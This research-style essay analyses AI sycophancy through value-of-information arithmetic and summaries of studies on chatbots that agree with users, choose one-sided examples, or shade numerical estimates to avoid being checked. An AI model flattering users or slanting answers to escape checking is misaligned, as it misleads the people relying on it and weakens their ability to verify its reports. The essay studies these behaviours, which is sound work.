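In an experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,183 people discussed politics with chatbots that either agreed or disagreed with them and, separately, either gave facts or didn't. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that one-sided facts were the main reason agreeing chatbots made people's views more certain and extreme, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. An agreeable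 answer can therefore contain many facts and still leave someone with a worse understanding of the issue.

### What a yes or a no is worth

Howard (1966) treated the value of information as a price, the most a decision-maker should pay to receive a message before choosing. It equals

E[payoff of the best choice given the message] − payoff of the best choice without it

where E averages over the messages that might arrive.

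Suppose the baker is 70% sure that the yeast is to blame, and the only other possibility is a cold kitchen. The baker can buy new yeast or move the dough somewhere warmer, and only the remedy that fits the cause will work. An assistant tells the baker whether the yeast is to blame, and it is right 90% of the time whichever the cause is.

In 100 such cases, the yeast is to blame in 70, and the assistant says yes in 63 of them. It also says yes in three of the other 30. A yes therefore raises the baker's belief to 63/66, or about 0.95. The assistant says no in the remaining 34 cases, and the yeast is to blame in seven of those, so a no lowers the belief to about 0.21.

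| Reply | How often | Belief that it's the yeast | Right choice if the baker ignores the reply | Right choice if the baker uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 66% | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| No | 34% | 0.21 | 21% | 79% |
| Average | | 0.70 | 70% | 90% |

The assistant raises the share of correct decisions from 70% to 90%. All of the gain comes from the cases where it answers no, because when it answers yes, the baker buys new yeast as already planned.

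*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) defines the value of a piece of news, once it has arrived, as the payoff from the choice that now looks best minus the payoff from the choice the person would otherwise have made. Both payoffs are judged by the new belief. By this definition, the yes is worth nothing to the baker. In the paper's example, a decision depends on whether a probability is above 0.5. News that moves someone from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth much more than news that moves them from 0.51 to 0.9, because only the first changes the decision.

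The yes still carries information, which can be measured in bits without reference to any decision. One such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the new belief p with the old belief q:

Σ p · log₂(p/q)

where Σ means adding up over the possible causes. The yes carries 0.30 bits and the no carries 0.75, for an average of 0.46.

Another approach is to use entropy, −Σ q · log₂ q, to measure the baker's uncertainty before and after the reply. The baker starts at 0.88 bits. A yes reduces this by 0.61 bits, while a no reduces it by only 0.15, because a baker who assigns a probability of 0.21 is almost as unsure as one who assigns 0.7. Frankel and Kamenica show that the two measures always agree on average, and here both give 0.46. But they rank the individual replies in opposite orders. The yes reduces the baker's uncertainty more, but the no changes the baker's mind more and is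 the only reply that improves the decision.

With a different decision, all of the value can come from the yes. Suppose a baker has a large stock of yeast and thinks there's a 70% chance it's dead. Throwing it out costs £90 if it's good, and baking with it for another day costs £10 in flat loaves if it's dead, so the baker should throw it out only if the chance that it's dead is above 90%. Without the assistant, the baker keeps the yeast, at an expected cost of £7. A no from the assistant wouldn't change that decision, but a yes raises the baker's belief that the yeast is dead to 95%, so the baker throws it out. Asking the assistant therefore lowers the expected cost to £3.40.

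### When a matching answer is worth nothing

If the assistant says yes whatever the cause, the baker's belief should stay at 0.7. The baker still makes the right choice 70% of the time, so the assistant adds no value. As the last row of the table shows, the average belief after a message equals the belief before it for anyone who updates correctly, so a yes can raise the baker's belief only if a no would have lowered it.

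An answer that matches the user's view carries no information if the user was already certain, or if the assistant would have been just as likely to give it if the user were wrong. Otherwise it carries some information, but it helps with a decision only if the extra confidence changes what the user does, including whether they keep checking. Its marginal value is zero if it changes no decision and does nothing else the user cares about, such as offering comfort.

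People sometimes test whether an assistant ever says no. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum between July and December 2025. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, or put the same question to a different model.

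Most assistants fall somewhere between honest advice and automatic agreement. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and an unsupported suggestion that conflicted with the answer the model would otherwise give. The suggestion was right in half the cases. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time.

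Suppose an assistant that would otherwise be right 90% of the time turned the same share of its noes to the baker into yeses:

| Share of noes that become yeses | Belief a yes justifies | Average information | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.46 bits | 90% |
| 21% (Opus 5's rate) | 0.88 | 0.30 bits | 86% |
| 78% (Sonnet 5's rate) | 0.74 | 0.06 bits | 74% |
| All | 0.70 | 0 | 70% |

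A no justifies a belief of 0.21 in every row where it can occur, but it becomes rarer as the model follows the user more often. At Sonnet 5's rate, the baker would hear one about 7% of the time instead of 34%. These rows only illustrate the effect. They don't predict how either model would advise a baker, because the rates come from exam questions and include cases where following the user improved the answer.

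Resisting the user's suggestions also doesn't make an assistant more informative if it resists everyone's. Opus 5 adopted a suggestion only 27% of the time when the prompt presented its source as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions to be less swayed by the user made models less responsive to trustworthy sources too.

Models followed a user's false claim about equally often whether they were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Shapira and colleagues take this as a sign that models give the claim too much weight as evidence, rather than agreeing to win approval. Either way, the user's own opinion, repeated by the assistant, looks like independent support. A baker who doesn't realise this will be 95% sure when 74% would be justified. If the baker asks why bread goes flat without mentioning yeast, the assistant has no guess to repeat.

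### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

An assistant can also mislead users without explicitly agreeing with them, by choosing examples that fit what they think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes what happens to someone who reasons correctly from such examples but doesn't know how the assistant chose them.

Suppose many people are each 70% sure that a restaurant is good. If it's good, 80% of its reviews are favourable, and if it's bad, 20% are. Each person tells an assistant whether they think it's good or bad and asks for a review. Batista and Griffiths assume that people name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, so 70% of them say "good" and 30% say "bad". An impartial assistant would pick one of the restaurant's reviews at random. A sycophantic assistant supplies a review as if the person were right, so those who said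 "good" get a favourable one 80% of the time and those who said "bad" get one 20% of the time.

A favourable review raises anyone's belief that the restaurant is good from 0.70 to 0.90, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.37. The averages come out as follows:

| | Average belief that the restaurant is good |
|---|---|
| Before any review | 0.70 |
| Said "good", sycophantic assistant | 0.80 |
| Said "bad", sycophantic assistant | 0.48 |
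| Everyone, sycophantic assistant | 0.70 |
| Everyone, impartial assistant, if the restaurant is bad | 0.48 |

The sycophantic assistant moves both groups towards what they said, and the overall average stays the same whether the restaurant is good or bad. The impartial assistant moves everyone towards the truth on average.

The proof is short. By Bayes' rule, a person who sees example d changes their belief in hypothesis h from p(h) to

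p(d given h) · p(h) / Z(d)

where Z(d) is the probability they gave to seeing d, averaged over all the hypotheses they consider possible. Because people name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the assistant draws examples from the hypothesis they name, Z(d) is also how often d actually appears. Averaging the new belief over the examples means multiplying by Z(d), which cancels the division. What remains is p(d given h) · p(h), added up over every possible d, and that is just p(h).

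The same holds in every later round. If people keep naming hypotheses in proportion to their current beliefs, about 70% of them will end up almost certain the restaurant is good and about 30% almost certain it's bad, whatever the food is like.

The outcome depends on what we assume people say. If everyone named the hypothesis they thought more likely, they would all say "good", and the average belief would rise to 0.80 after one review. If the restaurant were bad, the assistant would have moved people as a group away from the truth, which is worse than Batista and Griffiths' result.

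The users wrongly assume that the examples come from the world regardless of what they said. Someone who knew how the assistant chose the reviews would ignore them, because they would look the same whether the restaurant was good or bad. *Value-of-Information*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, includes the standard rule that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off. That rule applies to people who understand how their source chooses what to tell them.

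### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that was supposed to follow the rule.

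Many people start with a narrower guess, such as even numbers that go up by two. If the assistant then offers 8-10-12, the example is genuine but fits both rules. It also looks like strong evidence for the narrow one, because only eight of the 1,000 ordered sequences of three even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats allowed, go up by two each time. Someone who thinks the assistant chose at random therefore has good reason to become more confident in it.

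Participants got one of five versions of the assistant. Four of them gave these results:

| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default model, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if another 16% of the random group had failed to find the rule, its success rate would still have been about 25%.

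The random group's large fall in confidence was mostly justified. About 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end, and they had seen sequences that their guesses couldn't explain. Most users of the default model also had the wrong rule, but on average they had become more confident in their answers.

The evidence that contradiction helps is weaker. The gap between 14.1% and 8.4% was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Contradicting sequences did better than the default model, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). They did about half as well as random sequences, although both could show people that they were wrong, possibly because a sequence can rule out one guess and still suggest another wrong one. The researchers' example of a contradicting sequence, 2-8-14, rules out going up by two but still goes up by equal steps. Random sequences are more varied, so they can rule out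 several wrong guesses at once.

The fifth version had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, twice the rate with the default model, though Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of that difference. People who were flattered did no worse than those who used the default model, which fits Batista and Griffiths' view that the harm comes from which examples the assistant selects.

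Batista and Griffiths describe the default model as equivalent to the one that deliberately fitted people's guesses. For discovery, however, their test counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is twice the default model's success rate. The experiment also doesn't show why the default model chose as it did. They suggest that it may have learned from training that raters reward agreement, or that it may have taken a guess as a request for supporting examples. The puzzle took most people about five minutes and they had nothing at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller for beliefs that people care about.

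### Users who suspect that the assistant agrees too readily

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which suspicion helps a user but doesn't fully protect them. The simulated user starts out undecided about a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and a chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. In some share of its replies, the chatbot picks whatever evidence best supports the opinion, and otherwise it reports a fact at random. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

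If every reply is sycophantic and the chatbot can invent evidence, a trusting user ends up deluded half the time. Limiting the chatbot to true facts makes delusion less common. But even if only one reply in ten is sycophantic, delusion is more common than with an impartial chatbot, because selected true facts can still support a false belief.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. This user is deluded much less often. If the chatbot can invent evidence, the risk of delusion rises with sycophancy at first but falls once about 60% of replies are sycophantic, because the user notices the pattern and stops believing the chatbot. If the chatbot can use only true facts, the risk keeps rising. The researchers suspect that selectively presenting true facts leaves fewer signs for the user to detect.

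A chatbot that can invent evidence is less dangerous to a wary user if it is always sycophantic than if it is sycophantic about half the time. The simulated users reason perfectly, so these results show that delusion doesn't require poor reasoning, but they don't measure how often real people become deluded.

### Reassurance, acknowledgement and shared reasoning

People also want things from an answer besides new facts. An assistant that repeats a request before deleting a folder lets the user check that it has understood. Two colleagues who go through an argument together and agree on each step can act on it together, even if both had already accepted the conclusion. Someone awake at 3 a.m. after a bad diagnosis may just want company.

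A reply that changes no belief can still leave someone better off. This is a good objection to judging answers only by their value of information, but not to judging them by marginal value, because V(S) can include comfort as well as good decisions.

There is evidence that people get this kind of value from agreement. In an experiment separate from their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Participants rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths, but rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. In another experiment, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood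 them best, but no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

An answer that agrees with the user may matter most to people with nobody else to ask. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming replies, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, some participants valued emotional validation, often because they lacked similar support from people. Others disliked the same agreeableness, and one warned that a chatbot that never questions a person's behaviour could be dangerous. Both studies are good evidence that some people want affirmation, but neither measured whether it helped them.

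The comfort can have drawbacks. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions at the end than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. In the experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant also made people 0.39 standard deviations more certain about what to do next, though they didn't find it more informative.

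These experiments don't show that comfort requires agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral assistant by removing validating and affirming language from its replies, which may have removed acknowledgement as well as endorsement. An assistant can tell a user that a row with their sister sounds painful without saying the user was right.

Reassurance about a plan or a judgement also carries information only if the assistant might have disagreed. Studies that Chandra and colleagues cite found that some users who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted the sycophancy or even liked it. A user who discovers that an assistant praises every business plan may still enjoy talking to it, but its praise no longer gives them any reason to think that the plan will work.

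## Why people who judge answers may favour agreement

People may favour answers that agree with them because they enjoy hearing that they were right. They may also treat agreement as a sign that the source is reliable, which can be reasonable. And they may look less closely at answers they expected, and so miss more of the errors in them. These reasons can overlap, but they call for different remedies. An answer key would help raters who can't tell which answer is right, but it would do little about the pleasure of hearing that one was right.

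### Agreement as evidence of a reliable source

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) argues that readers who can't verify a story judge a newspaper partly by whether its stories fit what they already believe, so a newspaper that wants a good reputation has a reason to slant its stories toward those beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* points out that this can happen even if readers have no desire to see their beliefs confirmed.

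The argument works for assistants too. Suppose the baker from the earlier example, who is 70% sure that the problem is the yeast and not a cold kitchen, uses an assistant that is equally likely to be a good one, which is always right, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time whichever the cause is. In 1,000 such cases, the answers come out as follows:

| Answer | From the good assistant | From the poor assistant | Chance that the assistant is the good one |
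|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the yeast | 350 | 270 | 56% |
| Blames the cold | 150 | 230 | 39% |

The poor assistant contradicts the baker more often because most of its errors contradict what the baker thinks. It wrongly blames the cold in 140 cases and the yeast in only 60, since there are more yeast cases to get wrong. A baker who reasons correctly will therefore think better of an assistant that agrees (up from 50% to 56%) and worse of one that doesn't (down to 39%).

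The baker's opinion of the assistant is correct but a poor measure of how useful the answer was. As before, the baker changes what they do only if the assistant blames the cold, but here that answer also makes the assistant look worse.

The effect grows with the baker's confidence. If the baker thought the two causes equally likely, agreement would give no information about the assistant. If the baker were 95% sure of the yeast and the assistant blamed the cold, the chance that the assistant is the good one would fall to 11%.

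A rational judge's reason to reward agreement also depends on the poor assistant reporting only what its own evidence suggests. Suppose it also takes into account that the yeast is to blame in 70% of such cases. Its evidence is too weak to outweigh that, so it always blames the yeast. Only the good assistant would ever blame the cold, so disagreement would prove that the assistant is good, while agreement would lower the chance that it is good to 41%.

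If the baker later finds out the true cause, agreement with the baker's guess stops mattering. A correct answer raises the chance that the assistant is the good one to 62.5%, and a wrong answer lowers it to zero. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that news will be less biased when readers get independent evidence about what happened. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias.

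A rater who compares two drafts from the same assistant has an even simpler reason to favour agreement. If one draft names the yeast as the cause and the other names the cold, and neither gives any evidence, a rater who is 70% sure it was the yeast should choose the first. That choice will be right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone could do with that information. But if many raters share this belief, the draft that names the yeast wins every comparison, and the preference data make the yeast look like the certain cause.

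Favouring agreement is not a mistake as long as the rater's prior is sound, but if it isn't, the errors can build up. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a 2025 analysis by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang of people who judge a source by whether it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much.

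### Checking surprising answers more often

The economists Cheng and Reshidi show that an assistant's answers can lean towards what users believe even when nobody rewards agreement. In their model, this happens because users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

The model is about questions with a numerical answer. Suppose a homeowner expects a roof repair to cost £1,000, with a standard deviation of £100, and asks an assistant. The assistant has some evidence of its own, and an honest answer combines the two:

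honest answer = expected cost + β · (cost suggested by the evidence − expected cost)

Here β is the precision (one over the variance) of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the homeowner's expectation. It is close to 1 if the evidence is very good and close to 0 if it is very poor.

The company advertises its assistant's performance on, say, mathematics, which suggests a β of 0.97. The homeowner doesn't know that its true β on roof repairs is 0.3. If the homeowner expects a price of £1,000 and the evidence suggests £1,200, an honest assistant would answer £1,194 if it were as good as advertised, but £1,060 with its true β. The weaker the evidence, the closer an honest answer stays to what the homeowner already expected, so an answer far from that expectation is a sign of a reliable assistant.

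This reverses the baker's case, where agreement signalled reliability. Cheng and Reshidi attribute the difference to the kind of answer given. Gentzkow and Shapiro's sources name one of two possibilities, and a poor source names the less likely one too often. In this case the answer is an estimate, and a poor source's honest estimates are too cautious to be mistaken for a good source's.

The company wants users to believe that the assistant is as reliable as advertised. It decides in advance how the assistant will turn honest estimates into answers, and users know the rule it has chosen. The damage to the company's reputation has three parts:

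K + D · (share of answers that users check) + E[α(y) · (y − t)²] / 2v

K measures how much the overall pattern of answers differs from that of an assistant as good as advertised. D is the average damage when a user checks an honest answer. It is above zero because a less reliable assistant's answers tend to be farther from the truth. The last part is the extra damage from distortion. In it, t is the honest estimate, y is the answer the assistant gives, α(y) is the probability that users check y, and v is the uncertainty that would remain after an answer from an assistant as good as advertised.

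If users check every answer at the same rate, the middle part is the same whatever the assistant says. The company then has to weigh K against the damage from distortion, and its best policy is to exaggerate. The assistant multiplies the distance between each honest estimate and the homeowner's expectation by a fixed factor:

| Share of answers that users check | Factor | Answer when the honest estimate is £1,060 |
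|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | £1,108 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | £1,071 |
| All | 1.06 | £1,064 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. The damage from exaggeration grows with the square of the distance between the answer and the honest estimate, so a very small exaggeration does almost no damage but still makes the assistant look a little more reliable.

The best policy changes if users are more likely to check answers that surprise them. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the rate of checking is zero when an answer matches the user's expectation and rises towards 25% as answers get further from it. In the roof example, homeowners would check about 2% of answers of £1,010, 15% of answers of £1,030 and 24% of answers of £1,060. The company can therefore avoid some of the checks, and the damage they do, by keeping answers close to what the homeowner expects.

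With these figures, the best policy moves the answer towards the homeowner's expectation whenever the honest estimate is within about £80 of it, which covers about 85% of cases. For estimates farther away, the assistant still exaggerates, because the rate of checking has almost levelled off at that distance and a bolder answer leads to hardly any more checks.

Agreement itself brings no reward in this model, so Cheng and Reshidi conclude that a company could stop rewarding agreement in training and still have this incentive to produce it. Making users check everything would not make the assistant honest either, because it would go back to exaggerating. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest answers the company's best policy.

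The model also predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic, fading where the assistant is either nearly as good as advertised or extremely poor. In the first case, a check reveals little. In the second, the assistant's honest estimates are all so close to the user's expectation that the company has to spread them out to make them believable. Cheng and Reshidi point to a study by Çelebi and colleagues in which AI models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This is consistent with the model but only weak support for it, because an assistant that is less sure of the law also has more reason to defer to someone who claims to know it.

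The paper is theoretical, and it assumes a pattern of checking instead of measuring one. It also assumes that companies choose their assistants' answers with this kind of reputation in mind, which is a strong assumption about a training process. A simpler version of the idea requires only careless raters. Suppose raters check 10% of the answers they expected and 60% of those that surprised them, and that 20% of the answers in each group are wrong. They will find errors in 2% of the expected answers and 12% of the surprising ones. If they mark down only the errors they find, surprising answers will look six times as error-prone, although the two groups are equally reliable.

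Whether unequal checking is a mistake depends on what the person is trying to do. Cheng and Reshidi show that if answers are honest and a user only wants an accurate estimate, the user should check unsurprising answers more often than surprising ones, because surprising answers are more likely to come from a reliable assistant. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense if errors in them do more harm. A homeowner who hears £1,060 may go ahead as planned, while one who hears £1,400 might take out a loan. Cheng and Reshidi give the example of someone who is blamed for an error only if it led them to depart from the status quo.

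In the baker's case, checking surprising answers first is a good use of time even if all errors are equally harmful. An answer that blames the cold is wrong 37% of the time and an answer that blames the yeast is wrong 10% of the time, so a rater who can check only one should check the first. But the rater would be wrong to then treat the unchecked answer as if it had passed a check.

### Liking to hear agreement

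The most familiar explanation is that people like agreement. Psychologists have long studied one form of this, selective exposure, the tendency to choose information that supports one's existing views. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of article titles, half supporting each side. In a 1961 study by Adams, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in child development, then overwhelmingly chose to listen to the speech that favoured their own view.

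In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found that people moderately preferred information that supported their existing views. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* equates to choosing 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one.

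Results varied widely around the average. In a 1965 study by Berkowitz, people who had just received support for their view strongly preferred opposing information (an effect of −1.50), while those whose view had just been strongly challenged preferred supporting information (1.04). Across all the studies, the preference for supporting information was stronger when the issue touched on people's values or when they held their view with conviction. Hart and colleagues take this as evidence that people are partly defending themselves against the discomfort of being wrong.

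Rational inference doesn't explain all of these results. It predicts that people who are surer of their view will be quicker to dismiss a source that contradicts it. But Hart and colleagues found that more confident people had a weaker preference for supporting information. The test is imperfect because some of the studies measured confidence indirectly, for example by how anxious people generally were.

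People also chose opposing information when they had a use for it, such as learning the other side's arguments before a debate they expected to join. This suggests that the preference for agreement may be weaker when a user has a practical problem to solve than when they want to talk about an argument with their sister. Raters judge answers after reading them, but the meta-analysis covers only what people chose to read. Hart and colleagues deliberately left out studies of how much people liked material they had already seen.

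*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with a total of 2,405 Americans, on how people respond to assistants that agree with them. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of these experiments also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether people thought it came from a human or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a critical assistant.

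The table shows the estimated effect of agreement in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
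| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People preferred the agreeable answers in all three experiments. In the experiment that varied the source, agreement raised the quality rating by 0.90 points, while telling people that a human had written the reply raised it by 0.64. The effects were smallest in the live chat, but it is probably the best guide to ordinary use because people were talking about their own lives.

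The same answers made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The study recorded only what participants wrote and intended at the time, so some may have apologised later. Some may also have been right not to apologise, at least in the live chats, where nobody else had judged the conflict.

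The experiments had no neutral assistant, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking agreement. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as mild endorsement.

The results for politics are similar. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. The researchers first asked people how much they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. People consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and chose the agreeable ones when they could. Batista and Griffiths add that participants rated the agreeable answers as higher in quality.

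Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to one that disagreed made them less so. The agreeable chatbot also led people to think more highly of their own intelligence and empathy compared with the average person's.

However, assistants that favour the user's view don't always make people's views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. According to their abstract, which Human Progress reprinted, the assistant flattered people and gave more points for what they were already inclined to do. The advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not expected. This may be because even a one-sided answer can include an objection the person hadn't thought of. The chatbots in the political experiments had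 instructions to agree or to challenge, so they may have been more one-sided than an ordinary assistant.

A rater who is asked only which answer they prefer can truthfully choose the one that agrees with them because they enjoy agreement. The rater makes a mistake when they take that enjoyment for accuracy, which seems to happen often. Cheng and colleagues' participants frequently called sycophantic assistants "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the political experiments, people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the agreeable ones had presented only one side of the facts.

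### What would tell the explanations apart

These experiments show that people rate agreement highly, but not why. Someone who is sure of their view on gun control would expect an unbiased source to share it, so even the ratings of bias could reflect what people sincerely inferred. The agreeable answers were also persuasive. In the first experiment on imagined conflicts, people rated how much they were in the right at about 5.3 out of 7 after an agreeable reply and 3.3 after a critical one. Someone who has just been convinced by a reply will think it was a good one, whether or not they enjoyed it.

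Questions with known answers would make a better test. Researchers could record people's guesses, show them answers that match or contradict those guesses, and vary what people know when they rate the answers. The explanations predict different results:

| Situation | Inference about the source | Unequal checking | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see the correct answer before rating | No preference for agreement | No preference for agreement | Preference remains |
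| Raters can't check any answer | Preference remains | No preference for agreement | Preference remains |
| Raters hold a belief they hope is false | They favour the answer that agrees | They favour the answer that agrees | They favour the answer they hope for |

The last row separates agreement with what people believe from agreement with what they want to hear. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user while contradicting their stated belief. If such users rate it above an answer that confirms their fear, inference can't be the reason, because the reassuring answer conflicts with their prior.

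More than one explanation may be true. A rater could reasonably trust a familiar claim, skip checking it and enjoy being right, all at once. Researchers could estimate how much of the preference for agreement comes from not checking by requiring some raters, chosen at random, to look up every answer. If those raters' preference for agreement were half as strong as the other raters', about half of the preference would have come from not knowing which answers were correct, and some of the rest would probably come from enjoying agreement.

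All three explanations concern the beliefs of the rater, who may not be the user. If a user blames the yeast and a paid annotator suspects the cold, each explanation predicts that the annotator will favour the answer that blames the cold. Annotators would reward agreement with users only if they tend to share users' beliefs or put themselves in the user's place. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined conflicts suggest that people can put themselves in someone else's place, since participants rated agreement highly in disputes that weren't their own, but the participants had been told to imagine being the person involved. Users who rate answers in their own conversations don't have to imagine this, so their ratings are more likely than annotators' ratings to favour agreement with the user.

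## Whether human preference data rewards agreement

Preference data records which answer a rater chose but not why. If raters favour agreement for any of these reasons, they should choose the answer that agrees with the user more often than the other answer. Researchers have looked for this pattern in data that developers use for training.

### What a comparison can reveal

The value of the user's situation without an answer cancels when a rater compares two answers, but what the user knows can still change which answer adds more. Suppose two bakers ask in identical words why their bread is flat. One answer explains that yeast dies with age, and the other that dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen. With invented values:

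| | Value of the yeast answer | Value of the cold kitchen answer |
|---|---|---|
| New baker | 5 | 3 |
| Baker who already knows about old yeast | 0 | 3 |

If 80% of raters judge as the new baker would, the reward model learns to score the yeast answer log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than the other answer. The scores are the same for both bakers because their prompts are the same.

These raters meant to judge what the answer adds, but didn't know what the user knew. Others may not try to judge this and may simply choose the answer that fits what the user seems to think. In either case, the choice doesn't show which quality of the answer led to it, because an answer that agrees with the user may also be clearer, longer or more accurate than the other one.

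### Matching the user's beliefs in Anthropic's data

Mrinank Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to separate these qualities statistically. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more informative, more concise, or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are similar. The model is then

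P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each weight α shows how much a feature counts when the others are equal. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, managed about 72%, so the features capture most of what such a model learns.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. But no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user better and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

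The regression holds GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness and informativeness fixed, which makes it better evidence than a simple count of wins. But the label for matching is very broad. If a user asks for a dinner without meat, a vegetarian recipe matches their preferences better than a beef stew, and a rater who chooses it isn't rewarding sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also added the effects of matching what the user stated and what the user implied, because they couldn't reliably estimate the two separately. That may have helped the combined feature outrank features with only one label.

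They tested agreement with false beliefs more directly in an experiment with 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers generally preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They weren't the users who held the misconceptions, and they had no internet access, so their mistakes probably reflect the difficulty of judging a persuasive answer more than the pleasure of hearing agreement.

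### Small differences in four datasets

Myra Cheng and others (2026) compared how much social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image, appeared in the preferred and rejected answers of four preference datasets. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answers showed significantly more of it, but by small margins.

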